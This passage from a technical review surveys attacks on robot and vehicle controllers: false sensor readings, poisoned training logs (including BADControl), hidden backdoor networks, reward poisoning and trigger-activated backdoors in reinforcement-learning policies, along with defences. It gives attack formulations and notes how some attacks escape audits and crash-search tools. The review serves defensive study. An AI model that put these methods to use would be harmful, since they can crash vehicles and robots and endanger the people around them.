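On the real ANYmal, Shi and colleagues used only false commands and false orientation readings, because they could not reproduce the simulated forces accurately. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance on flat ground, and to protect the hardware they stopped the test just before it fell. When they scaled the errors down to 2°, it stayed up. Both results matched the simulation. They do not report how often they repeated the hardware test, so it shows that the attack can work on a real robot but not how reliably.

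The results also don't establish 2° as a safe limit, because the researchers only scaled down a sequence that the attacker had learned with errors of up to 3°. An attacker trained from the start with a limit of 2° might find a different sequence that works.

Errors of about 3° also occur without an attack. Shi and colleagues compared the robot's own estimate of its orientation with motion-capture measurements while it walked on a flat indoor floor, and the estimate was at times wrong by almost 3°. Errors are usually larger on slippery or uneven ground. Shi and colleagues conclude that the risk of such a failure in normal operation is not negligible. I would be more cautious about the risk from accidents than from attacks, because natural errors reach the necessary size but nothing coordinates them with the robot's commands from one step to the next.

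That coordination matters because, within the limits in the table, false commands, false orientation and pushes each failed alone, but any two together succeeded, as did all three. A simulated attack near a staircase suggests why. The attacker first used the commands to turn the robot and steer it towards the edge of the stairs, then made it fall. On flat ground, the attacker did not turn the robot first. An engineer who tests each input separately could therefore pass a controller that fails when two inputs are slightly wrong at once.

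The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) takes this result as evidence that attackers can exploit the phases of the gait when fewer feet support the body. It suggests that an attacker could read the stride from a video feed and time the interference accordingly. This is plausible, since Shi and colleagues' attacker did receive information about the gait. But they never tested timing separately from the rest of the attack, so their experiment doesn't establish the survey's conclusion.

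With the same limits on commands and orientation, Shi and colleagues also made a model predictive controller with no learned part fail on a simulated Unitree A1, a smaller four-legged robot. Replacing the neural network with a classical controller would therefore not by itself remove the weakness. The researchers did not measure the smallest error that would topple the robot under this controller, so the test does not show which kind of controller is more robust.

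### Retraining against the attacker

Shi and colleagues then continued the controller's training in simulation, with a 5 per cent chance that a robot would face the learned attacker instead of random disturbances. They kept the share low because a robot that meets the attacker too often becomes overcautious. Afterwards they trained a new attacker against the improved controller and allowed it orientation errors of up to 5°. The new attacker failed in simulation and on the real robot, even when an operator disturbed the robot at the same time. The retrained controller also kept the robot upright on a wet, slippery whiteboard and on a soft mattress, where the robot had quickly lost its balance under the original controller.

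The improvement barely affected tracking accuracy. On four kinds of simulated terrain, the average error in following the commanded speed changed by at most 0.008 metres per second.

A new attacker is a much stricter test than a replay of the old one, because it can search for remaining weaknesses. In one simulation, Shi and colleagues let an attacker push the simpler robot only towards one side, retrained the controller against it, and then allowed pushes towards both sides. The next attacker pushed towards the other side and the robot fell again, because retraining had repaired only the weakness that the earlier attacker had found. The 5° result is more encouraging, but each run of the method tends to settle on a single strategy, and none of these attackers altered the 208 ground heights, which they consider likely to be vulnerable too.

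In a later study on a Unitree G1 humanoid, *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept the smoothness penalty and added another for every step at which the attacker interferes, so that it would interfere selectively. In simulation, the attacker did nothing on flat ground but interfered briefly as the robot prepared to climb stairs, making it fall. When the attacker interfered constantly during training and its attacks were strong enough, the controller became so cautious that it performed worse in undisturbed conditions than one trained with random variation.

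The researchers then compared controllers on the real humanoid, with 20 attempts on each terrain:

| Terrain | Trained with random variation | Retrained against the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

On grass the difference was three attempts out of 20, which could be chance, but the retrained controller did better on all five terrains. In a test of trajectory tracking, the robot had to imitate a 48-second dance. The controller trained with random variation alone accumulated tracking errors until the robot lost its balance after 26 seconds, while the retrained controller finished the dance. These tests show that training against an attacker helps with ordinary difficulties. They don't show how well the robot would resist deliberate interference, because nobody attacked the real humanoid.

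### An attack computed from recordings of safe driving

Shi and colleagues trained their attacker against the controller it would later attack, which an outsider usually cannot do. Fan and colleagues therefore asked what an attacker could achieve with only 20 recordings of safe runs and a copy of the task to practise in. The copy provides the task reward but does not show what counts as a violation. The attacker builds three models from the recordings and the copy.

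The first is a score ĉ that estimates how likely an observation is to lie outside the permitted region. The attacker trains a controller of its own in the copy of the task and compares the observations it meets there with those in the recordings. Training the score minimises

average of (ĉ + 1)² over the recordings + average of (ĉ − 1)² over the practice runs

If an observation has frequency p in the recordings and q in the practice runs, the best possible score is (q − p)/(q + p). A speed that occurs only in the recordings gets −1, one that occurs only in the practice runs gets 1, and one that is three times as common in the practice runs as in the recordings gets 0.5. A controller trained to maximize reward without information about the speed limit will often exceed it, while the recorded driver almost never does, so high speeds get high scores.

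The attacker then continues to train its own controller, adding a penalty wherever the score is positive. After two rounds, this controller can do the task roughly within the limits that the recordings imply, and it becomes the surrogate, π_s. The remaining model, f, learns from the recordings to predict the next observation from the current one and the command.

At each step of the attack, the attacker looks for the error δ within the budget that maximises

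ĉ(f(y, π_s(y + δ)))

The surrogate receives the false measurement and issues a command, f predicts where that command would take the machine, and ĉ rates the result. f uses the true measurement y because it reflects the machine's actual state. The attacker has all three models and can therefore calculate the gradient without querying the victim.

The car from the simulation studies holds 1.46 metres per second under a limit of 1.50. If the surrogate also accelerates at twice the difference between 1.46 and the measured speed, and f adds a tenth of the acceleration to the speed, a false reading of 1.41 leads to a predicted speed of 1.47, and a false reading of 1.51 leads to 1.45. The higher speed is rarer in the recordings and gets the higher score, so the attacker sends 1.41 to the real controller. The attack works if the real controller also speeds up when its reading is too low, even if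 it doesn't resemble the surrogate in any other way.

A weakness of ĉ is that it measures how unusual an observation is, not how dangerous it is. If the attacker's own controller were just clumsy and drove too slowly, low speeds would get high scores, and the attack would slow the victim down. Fan and colleagues checked for this by retraining the score with shuffled labels, so that it no longer distinguished recordings from practice. To isolate the effect of the score, they gave the attacker the victim's network instead of the surrogate. The table shows the average safety cost over 20 simulated runs at a budget of 0.10.

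| Task | Random errors | Score from shuffled labels | Score from correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Circle | 39.1 | 52.8 | 100.7 |
| Car-Run | 34.0 | 49.8 | 70.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 11.7 | 14.9 | 68.8 |
| Drone-Run | 128.8 | 83.9 | 267.1 |

The correct labels helped in every task, so the recordings contain information about where the limits are, even though they show few or no violations.

### How well it worked in simulation

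The full attack, using the surrogate instead of the victim's network, gave these average costs over 50 runs. Runs lasted up to 300 steps in the first four tasks and up to 1,001 in MetaDrive, a driving simulator.

| Task | Budgets | No attack | Smallest budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Circle | 0.05–0.20 | 1.14 | 80.60 | 124.80 |
| Car-Run | 0.05–0.20 | 0.10 | 1.88 | 256.62 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.01–0.05 | 0.16 | 27.18 | 54.82 |
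| Drone-Run | 0.05–0.20 | 0.00 | 8.68 | 256.14 |
| MetaDrive | 0.003–0.007 | 0.01 | 7.73 | 11.93 |

Fan and colleagues tested three budgets per task. The attack caused more violations than random errors in 12 of the 15 conditions. In seven of them, it also caused more than both of Liu and colleagues' attacks that use the victim's estimates of future cost and reward. It did worse than random errors in Car-Run at the smallest budget and in Drone-Run at the two smaller ones. An attacker without access to the victim may therefore need a larger budget for calculated errors to do better than random ones.

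In MetaDrive, the average reward was between 246.7 and 255.8 under attack and 256.5 without one, so an operator who watched only the reward would have noticed little. The harm was also small, at about 12 speeding steps per run. Drone-Run is a less convincing example of a hidden attack. Fan and colleagues point out that the reward rose from 829 to 964 as the budget and the cost increased, but even 964 is 15 per cent below the 1,137 that the same controller earned without an attack.

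The attacker does not need recordings of the victim. In a further experiment, Fan and colleagues built the attack from recordings of one controller and used it on another trained separately for the same task. Over 33 comparisons, the median cost was 1.03 times the cost with the victim's own recordings. Keeping its driving logs secret would therefore do little to protect a company if a competitor published logs of a similar vehicle doing the same job.

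The attack was not consistently reliable in the same experiment. With the victim's own recordings, it beat random errors in only 19 of the 33 comparisons, compared with 25 when it used recordings from another controller. In Car-Run, the attacker sometimes failed to recover a useful score because violations were rare, and in one case switching to other recordings raised the cost from 4.9 to 102.4. An attacker who can't test the result on the victim wouldn't know which recordings to choose.

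### The robot car

In Fan and colleagues' physical trial, the ROSMASTER R2 robot car drove 300-step segments of its indoor track. A workstation received the sensor data, calculated the commands and ran the attack. The safety cost is the share of the 300 steps in which the car exceeds 0.36 metres per second, turns faster than 0.85 radians per second, or can no longer drive because it has left the track. All results in the table are for a budget of 0.1.

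| Attack | Gradients from | Runs that left the track | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Random errors | – | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| Largest change in the command | Surrogate | 4 of 10 | 34.7% |
| Largest change in the policy's probabilities | Surrogate | 6 of 15 | 30.8% |
| Highest recovered score | Surrogate | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Highest predicted cost | Victim's cost estimates | 3 of 10 | 22.5% |
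| Largest change in the command | Victim | 5 of 5 | 83.9% |
| Highest recovered score | Victim | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |

With the same surrogate, attacks using the recovered score sent the car off the track in 17 of 19 runs, compared with 10 of 25 for the two simpler objectives. The score therefore helps considerably when the attacker has no access to the controller. When the attacker had access to the victim's network, changing the command as much as possible worked just as well. On a narrow track almost any large steering error ends the run, so the choice of objective matters less than in Liu and colleagues' simulations. The attack that followed the victim's own cost estimates did poorly because it mainly reduced the throttle.

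Random errors caused no exits in the five runs in this table, but with so few runs the true exit rate could still be as high as 45 per cent. A test at twice the budget gives firmer evidence. Random errors caused no exits in nine runs, while the recovered score with gradients from the victim's network caused exits in all nine, half of them within about 35 steps.

The trial is weaker evidence about safe reinforcement learning than it appears from the exit counts, because the safety cost during training covered only speeding. Leaving the track instead lowered the reward by 10 points. The attack therefore caused the car to fail at its task more than to exceed its trained safety limit. In the median run under attack, the car drove for 93 steps, so most of the cost came from the 207 steps it did not drive. The attack was also not hidden, since anyone in the room could see the car leave the track.

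An operator decided when the car had left the track and then ended the run. Borderline cases therefore depended on the operator's judgement, but this could hardly explain the difference between 17 exits and none. The researchers also ran the attacks in blocks over four sessions instead of mixing them, so a draining battery or changing light could have favoured one attack. They ended each session with a run without interference, and the car stayed on the track every time.

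A more serious limit is that Fan and colleagues altered the 128 numbers that summarise the camera image, not the image itself. Compromised software can set those numbers freely, but someone holding a poster in front of the camera can produce only the combinations that some real image would give, and these may not include the harmful ones.

### Later tests on real hardware

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) ran the attack calculations on the vehicle's own computer in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*. Their small robot car uses a network to find a target point on the road ahead and steers towards it with a simple formula. Each run had 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds of attack, with ten runs per attack. They measured how far the steering command differed from its average in undisturbed driving:

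| Attack | Change in steering | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the network's output | 0.72 | 0.3% |
| Iterative gradient attack on the image | 0.42 | 68.5% |
| False lane lines from a projector | 0.27 | 4.0% |
| Delaying or dropping camera frames | Under 0.1 | About 75% |

The gradient attack overloaded the processor, so the car processed less than a third of its usual number of images. An attacker with a separate computer, like the workstation in Fan and colleagues' trial, would avoid this slowdown, which could reveal the attack. The slowdown probably caused little of the steering error, since delaying or dropping frames slowed the car's vision even more but hardly changed the steering.

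These numbers are weak evidence of how dangerous a calculated error is. The budget for the gradient attack was about 22 per cent of the image's full brightness range, which is plainly visible. The attack started from random noise of up to that size and then took ten steps, each a hundredth of the budget, so most of the change was still random. Nguyen and colleagues did not report how often the car left its lane. They compared the steering with an average, so an ordinary bend also counts as a deviation.

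The projector is the only attack in the table that reaches the network through a working camera. Printed patterns can also reach a network this way. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a printed patch in the workspace of a real robot arm cut the success rate from 72 to 12 per cent in one task and from 58 to 8 per cent in another, with 50 trials per condition. The arm was handling objects, so the trials measured task failure, not deviation from a path. They show that a calculated pattern can still work after it is printed and viewed through a real lens under room lighting, which the trials on ANYmal and the robot car did not test.

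## Attacks on training data and on the controller file

Poisoned data can lead a sound design method to a controller that fails. Suppose a machine's deviation x from its path follows

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k)

where k counts time steps and u is the command. Without a command, the deviation grows by a fifth at every step. The designer doesn't know this equation and estimates it from a log of past runs, in which an attacker has divided every command by four. When the machine was at a deviation of 1 and received a command of −0.8, for instance, it moved to 0.4, but the log gives the command as −0.2. The falsified log fits the equation x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + 4u(k) perfectly, so commands look four times as strong as they are.

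The designer wants the deviation to halve at every step and chooses u = −0.175x, because 1.2 − 4 × 0.175 = 0.5. On the real machine the factor is 1.2 − 0.175 = 1.025, so the deviation grows by 2.5 per cent per step and doubles in 28 steps. A simulation built from the same log would show the deviation halving as intended. With correct data, the designer would have chosen u = −0.7x.

This attack makes the machine unstable only if commands look more than 3.5 times as strong as they are. If they looked three times as strong, the real factor would be 0.967 and the machine would still return to its path, though slowly. An engineer who knows roughly how strong the motors are would probably notice a distortion above 3.5, so researchers have looked for smaller changes that do as much damage.

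### Finding the most damaging changes

Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, describe the attacker's task as one optimisation problem with another inside it:

choose u′ and y′ to maximise A(K′), where K′ is the controller K that minimises L(u′, y′, K),

subject to ‖u′ − u‖ ≤ δᵤ and ‖y′ − y‖ ≤ δ_y

Here u and y are the logged commands and measurements, and u′ and y′ are the falsified ones. The designer solves the inner problem by picking the controller that scores best on the falsified log under a criterion L. The attacker solves the outer problem, where A measures how badly that controller performs on correct data. The attacker must therefore know the design method and be able to read the log, but doesn't need the machine's equations. By calculating how each logged number affects the controller's gains, the attacker obtains a gradient and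 can follow it to a good attack, though not necessarily the best one.

Their main test used virtual reference feedback tuning, which sets a controller's gains directly from a log. The designer specifies how the finished loop should respond, then works out which reference would have made that loop produce the logged measurements. The method picks the gains that would have turned that reference into the logged commands. The log covered 512 steps of a simulated flexible transmission, a standard test case in control engineering. The table shows how often the poisoned controller made the loop unstable when the log came from random commands. The sizes of the changes are relative to the whole signal.

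| Change in logged commands | Measurements changed by 1% | By 3.7% | By 5.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 34.4% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 0% | 54.7% | 88.9% |

When the attacker did not alter the commands, at most one run in 512 became unstable at any setting. Random noise amounting to 20 per cent of the commands hardly affected the controller. Comparing the calculated attack with this noise somewhat favours the attack, because the noise changed only the commands, while the worst attacks also changed the measurements.

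The loop became unstable less often when the log came from a single step command (at most 47.1 per cent of runs) than when it came from random commands (the 88.9 per cent in the table). This is harder to explain, because random commands make a log more informative, and Russo and Proutiere prove that a falsification of a given size can move the gains less when the log is more informative. Part of the reason may be that the attacker maximised the designer's error rather than instability. With the step command and a 20 per cent change in the commands, instability fell from 47.1 to 1.6 per cent of runs as the attacker gained more freedom to change the measurements. Extra freedom would not have reduced instability if the attacker had been aiming for it.

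Russo and Proutiere conclude that designers should strictly check the integrity of the logged commands. This is practical because the designer usually chose those commands for the experiment and can keep a separate copy.

### Data that spoil every design

An attacker who can't change the commands can still succeed by making much larger changes to the measurements. Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026) proved in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* that such an attacker doesn't need to know how the designer works.

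In the example, the attacker falsifies the logged deviations so that the machine's own factor looks like −0.8 instead of 1.2. A designer who wants a factor of 0.5 then chooses u = 1.3x, and the real factor is 2.5. A more cautious target wouldn't help, because the real factor is always 2 higher than the apparent one. Any design that looks stable has an apparent factor between −1 and 1, so its real factor is between 1 and 3.

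A machine with several state variables has a matrix A in place of the 1.2, a matrix B for the effect of the commands, and a controller matrix K. The eigenvalues of A + BK take over the role of the factor, and the loop is stable if all of them are smaller than 1 in size. The poisoned data seem to come from a machine with A + δI, where I is the identity matrix, which shifts every eigenvalue by δ:

real eigenvalue = apparent eigenvalue − δ

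The designer makes the magnitude of every apparent eigenvalue smaller than 1, so the magnitude of every actual eigenvalue is larger than |δ| − 1. If |δ| is at least 2, all the actual eigenvalues have magnitudes above 1.

The proof assumes that the machine is linear, that the designer can measure its full state, and that the logged commands vary enough to determine its equations. The controller must be a fixed linear rule that stabilises the machine inferred from the data. Digge and colleagues also show that 2 is the smallest uniform shift that defeats every such controller. With a shift of 1.5 in the example, a design with an apparent factor of −0.9 would still work because its real factor would be 0.6. But an attacker who can guess the designer's target needs a much smaller shift. If the planned factor is 0.5, a shift of 0.6 defeats the design by raising the real factor to 1.1.

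The attack was tested on a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables, using 15 logged steps. A standard method found a controller that looked stable on the poisoned data but made the real system unstable, with all four eigenvalues larger than 1. The result was the same with moderate measurement noise.

Digge and colleagues consider the attack difficult to detect because the falsified log is consistent with some linear machine. An automatic consistency check would accept it. But in the reactor simulation, the false values diverged exponentially from the true ones, and in the one-dimensional example, an undisturbed machine would appear to switch sides of its path at every step. An engineer who plotted the data would probably become suspicious, and a cautious first trial would reveal the instability. The attack is most dangerous where software designs and installs controllers without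 anyone plotting the data or a cautious first trial.

However, checking the log alone can't show for certain whether it was falsified. Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026), in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, prove this for logs in which an attacker can rewrite some of the measurements but not the commands. They construct a second machine whose falsified log is identical to the genuine log of the first. The same problem arises with the divided commands, since a machine with motors four times as strong would have produced exactly that log without tampering. Knowing how many sensor records the attacker changed doesn't help. A designer needs outside knowledge, such as the strength of the motors or a stretch of data known to be clean.

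If the speed records are in unprotected storage, a designer who relies only on the log can't guarantee that the controller will respect a speed limit. Shinohara and colleagues therefore propose a predictive controller that starts with only the protected records. Once it has gathered enough fresh measurements in operation, it reconstructs part of the unprotected records and uses all the sensors. They prove that it then performs as well as a predictive controller with a correct model, provided the protected sensors are enough to determine the machine's state and the commands in operation vary enough. The proof also assumes that the fresh measurements haven't been falsified, so it doesn't cover an attacker who both poisons the log and spoofs the sensors.

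Defenders can also poison data. In *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (2025), an attacker tries to learn the best attack from a system's data, and the defender corrupts those data so that the attacker learns a worse one.

### BADControl: overreacting to one rhythm

A controller that is unstable from the start will rarely pass its first test. *BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara et al., USENIX Security 2026) describes an attack that poisons the log so that the controller stays stable and drives normally but overreacts to disturbances that arrive in one particular rhythm.

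The line-following robot from the theory section shows how this is possible. With its steep controller, a constant error in the measured position moved the robot by the size of the error, a gain of 1. When the error changed sign at every step, the gain was 9. Engineers call the gain at every rhythm, from slow to fast, the frequency response, and its highest value the H∞ norm. They normally use this norm to keep controllers from overreacting. BADControl uses it the other way round:

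choose the changes Δ to maximise ‖G_K‖∞, where K is the controller designed from the log plus Δ

G_K is the finished control loop. The attacker may change only a set share of the logged numbers, each by at most ε, and must keep the loop stable. As in Russo and Proutiere's attack, the designer's own method then produces the harmful controller from the altered data.

Burbano and colleagues falsified the data used to set the gains of two classical controllers, LQR and PID. PID sets its command from the error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. For an LQR controller that keeps a car in its lane, changing 10 per cent of the logged numbers by at most a thousandth of the largest value in the log raised the peak gain from 1 to 2.5. Changing all the numbers within the same limit raised it to 5.

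The first test was on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. Three simulated cars drove in a row at 72 to 104 km/h, with the attacker in front, an uninvolved car in the middle and the victim at the back. The attacker sped up and slowed down in the rhythm that makes the victim's poisoned controller overreact. The middle car's clean cruise control copied these speed changes and so passed them on to the victim.

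| Attacker's strongest acceleration | Crashes, poisoned PID | Crashes, poisoned LQR | Crashes, clean controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 3.0 m/s² | 33.3% | 77.8% | 0% |
| 3.5 to 5.0 m/s² | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The 100 per cent crash rate therefore applies to hard braking and acceleration, up to about half the acceleration of gravity. In one run with milder changes, the victim was still braking when the car ahead sped up again, and still speeding up when that car next braked. The victim hit the middle car at a speed difference of 19 km/h, while the attacker drove on unharmed. The rhythm doesn't have to be exact. Random variations of up to 0.6 m/s² in the attacker's acceleration did not change how often the victim crashed, and with variations of up to 1 m/s² it still crashed about 60 per cent as often. I suspect ordinary stop-and-go traffic could sometimes excite such a controller too,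 although the researchers did not test this.

In the second test, patches on the road made the measured centre of the lane swing from side to side. The poisoned PID controller put 62 per cent of the car's width over the lane line, and the poisoned LQR controller put 43 per cent over. Clean controllers put none over, but only because Burbano and colleagues had made the disturbance just strong enough for a clean car to touch the line. Distance from the lane centre is therefore more informative, and it was 0.76 m with a clean controller, 2.05 m with the poisoned PID controller and 1.65 m with the poisoned LQR controller.

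The researchers then repeated the distance test with two small robot cars driving at about 1 metre per second. The poisoned controller crashed in half of the runs when the lead car varied its speed by up to 0.25 metres per second, and in every run when it varied by 0.50 or 0.75. The clean controller never crashed. These runs confirm that a real machine can have the hidden weakness, but are weaker evidence about poisoning itself because the researchers computed the bad controller from a model of the robot and installed it directly.

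A designer could easily miss the weakness. Burbano and colleagues ran Acero, a program that searches for driving manoeuvres that cause crashes, 30 times on each poisoned controller. It found one crash for PID and none for LQR. At every step, Acero picks the action that brings the cars closest to a collision, but this attack first has to let the gap widen. A control engineer could look for the peak by computing the frequency response of the finished loop, a routine calculation. But this requires a model of the car, and a model fitted to the same poisoned log might not show the peak.

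### Two defences against BADControl

The simpler defence is regularisation, which adds a penalty to the design criterion to discourage extreme solutions. For PID, the penalty applies to the controller gains. Burbano and colleagues tried penalties of different strengths and reported the lowest peak they reached. The table lists their peaks as plain gains, converted from decibels.

| Poisoned controller | Peak gain without a penalty | Lowest peak gain with a penalty |
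|---|---|---|
| PID, distance | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| LQR, distance | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| PID, lane | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| LQR, lane | 1.9 | 1.0 |

(The figure of 1.9 does not match the 2.5 they report for the lane-keeping LQR controller in their test of different amounts of poisoning, and they don't explain the difference.)

The penalty did not help the controller with the highest peak. In the LQR method that Burbano and colleagues used, it acts on intermediate quantities in the calculation instead of the gains. As the penalty grows, the design approaches the controller obtained by first fitting a model to the log, and a model fitted to a poisoned log can still lead to a bad controller. In PID, a growing penalty pushes all the gains towards zero, which removes the peak but eventually leaves a controller that does nothing. Burbano and colleagues do not report how much tracking accuracy is lost with the penalty,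 or any crash tests with it. The missing crash tests matter because a peak of only 1.5 was enough for the PID car to crash in every run with strong manoeuvres.

Their other defence, for LQR only, builds the possibility of poisoning into the design:

minimise the usual cost L(K), subject to ‖G_K‖∞ < γ for every machine that fits the log when each number may be wrong by up to ε

Infinitely many machines fit the log in this sense, but a theorem called the matrix S-lemma replaces all the resulting conditions with a single matrix inequality that standard software can solve. The resulting controller provably keeps its peak gain below γ for any attack within ε. In the distance test, its frequency response stayed close to that of a clean controller despite the poisoned log, and in several simulations the attacker could not cause a crash.

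The guarantee depends on ε, which the designer has to guess. If ε is too small, the guarantee does not cover stronger falsifications, and the exponentially growing changes in Digge and colleagues' attack would exceed any reasonable ε. If ε is too large, no single controller may be able to satisfy the condition for every machine that fits the log. The allowance for error also grows with the length of the log, so a longer log does not necessarily make the guarantee easier to obtain.

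### A second network in the controller file

An attacker who can change the finished controller doesn't have to predict what a designer will do with false data. Younesi and colleagues added a backdoor, in the form of a small second network, to the tracking controller of a simulated two-wheeled shop-inventory robot. The main network was the clone described earlier, whose tracking error was about 5 per cent larger than that of the original rule. This gap comes from the cloning, not the backdoor, because the researchers trained the second network separately and did not change the main network.

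The second network receives the robot's position, its heading and its target, and outputs a single number m. The software multiplies both wheel speeds by m before it sends them to the motors:

left wheel speed = m × left command, right wheel speed = m × right command

The value of m is close to 1 almost everywhere, so the robot drives as usual, but it changes in a 20 by 20 cm zone around the charging station. Younesi and colleagues chose this place because the robot goes there regularly to charge and to correct its position estimate, and because staff might mistake a failure there for an ordinary fault.

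The researchers trained two versions. In one, m fell to 0 in the zone, and the robot stopped about 9 cm short of the station. In the other, m rose to 10 and the wheels suddenly sped up. To measure how well the backdoor kept to its zone, they averaged the distance of m from 1 and divided it by the range of m in training. A score of 1 means the backdoor is fully active, and 0 means it is fully dormant.

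| Version | Score inside the zone | Score outside the zone |
|---|---|---|
| Stop (m = 0) | 0.901 | 0.011 |
| Speed up (m = 10) | 0.925 | 0.034 |

Because the range in that version is 9, the last figure means that m differed from 1 by an average of 0.31 outside the zone. Most of this difference probably occurred just before the robot entered the zone, since m stays near 1 for most of the run. Anyone who compared the wheel speeds with those of a clean robot on the same approach might notice it.

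The tenfold speed-up is also small in absolute terms. At 10 cm from the station, the rule that the main network imitates sets a speed of 2 cm per second, so the sped-up robot would move at 20 cm per second, which is slower than walking pace. The simulation models only the robot's motion, with no obstacles or people to hit. It shows that a hidden network can take over the wheels at a chosen place, but it does not test the assumption that this could cause a collision.

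Anyone able to add a network to the robot's software could also add any other code, such as a single line that stops the wheels whenever the robot enters a given square. Younesi and colleagues concede that such a rule could achieve much the same effect, but reply that a code audit would find it more easily because its purpose is written out. A trained network's purpose is spread over thousands of weights that a reader can't interpret.

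I find the reply only partly convincing. An auditor can't interpret the weights, but can see that a second network multiplies the wheel speeds and ask what it is for. The second network has five inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons, small enough for the verification methods in the theory section to calculate the range of m over the whole shop floor. The attack therefore works best where nobody examines the structure of a controller file, and where the robot accepts files without checking that they come from the manufacturer and are unchanged.

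### False rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an attacker can also tamper with the rewards, usually to make the policy learn a particular behaviour while changing as few rewards as possible. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, worked out when a few changes are enough. An ideal attack leaves the reward for the target behaviour untouched and makes every alternative look worse, so the attacker needs to falsify fewer rewards as the policy settles on that behaviour.

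Some tasks don't allow this. Suppose a robot's reward is its speed multiplied by a fixed number, and an attacker wants it to drive at 1 metre per second although 2 would earn more. If the reward at 1 metre per second must stay the same, so must the fixed number, and therefore the reward at 2. The attacker would have to give rewards that aren't proportional to speed, and keep doing so throughout training. For tasks whose rewards and state changes are linear in a known set of features, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues test which case applies by computing ε*, the largest margin by which the attacker can make the desired behaviour look best without changing that behaviour's reward. An attack that needs little total change to the rewards exists exactly when ε* is above zero.

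Real robots rarely fit this linear form, so the researchers learned linear approximations of more complex tasks. The test predicted which of them were hard to poison, but the researchers note that it guarantees nothing about the original tasks. A designer could use the test to compare ways of writing a reward, but not to certify that a reward is hard to poison.

### Backdoors learned in training

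Reinforcement learning can also train a backdoor into the policy itself, without any added network. The policy then behaves normally until a trigger appears. *PNAct* (2025) describes this for safe reinforcement learning, where the backdoored policy violates its safety limits only in runs with the trigger. Measuring the average safety cost in ordinary test runs can't reveal such a policy, because the cost is low when the trigger is absent.

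The trigger can be a single image or a series of events, which *BehaviorGuard* (2026) calls instant and sequential triggers. Its examples are a small patch in the picture and a sequence of four actions. BADControl's rhythm is similar to a sequential trigger, since no single change of speed would look unusual to a monitor.

Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, showed that an attacker doesn't need access to the rewards. Their attacker supplies the simulator in which the victim trains a policy. The simulator occasionally shows the trigger, and if the policy doesn't respond with the attacker's chosen action, the simulator carries out random actions for a while. Random actions usually earn little, so the policy learns to respond to the trigger with the chosen action to do its own task well.

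The trigger appeared in 1 per cent of training steps. In three standard simulated control tasks, the trained policies responded to it as the attacker intended 92 to 99 per cent of the time. Two older attacks that do falsify rewards, which the researchers adapted to continuous commands, reached at most 66 per cent in the same tasks. Performance without the trigger changed little in most tasks, but in one where a robot carries a ball to a table, the average reward fell from 441 to 393.

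Rathbun and colleagues also ran the policies on two real robots. One normally crossed an intersection without hitting another robot, but with the trigger in view it drove straight ahead and crashed. The trigger made the other turn sharply and drop its ball. They give example runs and recorded speeds for these robots but no success rates, so the 92 per cent applies only to simulation.

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports rates for a real robot. The small wheeled robot used a camera and a laser scanner to reach a goal among obstacles, and the trigger was a printed patch on the floor. Depending on the version, the patch made the robot turn left or right, stop, or drive straight at an obstacle. The table shows results for two training algorithms, with 5 per cent of the training steps poisoned.

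| Training algorithm | Reached the goal, clean policy | Reached the goal, backdoored policy without the patch | Obeyed the patch | Obeyed the patch, three older attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.1% | 89.1% | 83.5% | 21.3–57.0% |
| TRPO | 93.4% | 90.7% | 76.3% | 11.9–46.5% |

The attacker could not influence the laser scanner, but the robot still drove at obstacles despite the scanner's correct readings. A second sensor therefore gives little protection when the same policy has learned how to combine the readings from both. An independent module that brakes whenever the scanner detects an obstacle would protect the robot better, as long as the attacker can't retrain that module too.

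One of the older attacks, SleeperNets, succeeded every time in Rathbun and colleagues' tests on video games but only 21.3 and 11.9 per cent of the time on this robot. Success rates from games are therefore a poor guide to the risk for real machines. Huang and colleagues also assume more access than the 5 per cent figure suggests. Their attacker continues training a finished policy with an extra objective, which someone who can only add false examples to a data set could not do.

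Rathbun and colleagues know of no defence that applies directly to the simulator attack. Existing methods compare a suspicious policy's inputs with clean training data, which a victim with a malicious simulator doesn't have. As an immediate precaution, they recommend simulators whose source code the user can inspect. Even then, an inspector could mistake the attack for the random disturbances that designers routinely add to simulators to make policies more robust.

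## Tests of defences

The car from the simulation studies holds 1.46 metres per second under a limit of 1.50, and an attacker who lowers its speed reading by 0.05 makes it settle at 1.51. If the car aimed for 1.44 instead, the same attack would take it only to 1.49, but every trip would be slightly slower, even without an attack. Lowering the controller's gain would only delay the violation, as the line-following robot's constant error suggests. With half the gain, the car would pass the limit after 1.6 seconds instead of 0.8.

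Anyone who tests a defence therefore has to measure the violations under attack and also what the machine loses when nobody attacks it.

### Adversarial training and smoothness regularisation

In adversarial training, the controller practises on observations that an attacker has already falsified. Liu and colleagues write the goal as

maximise J_r(π, ν), subject to J_c(π, ν) ≤ κ for every attack ν within the budget

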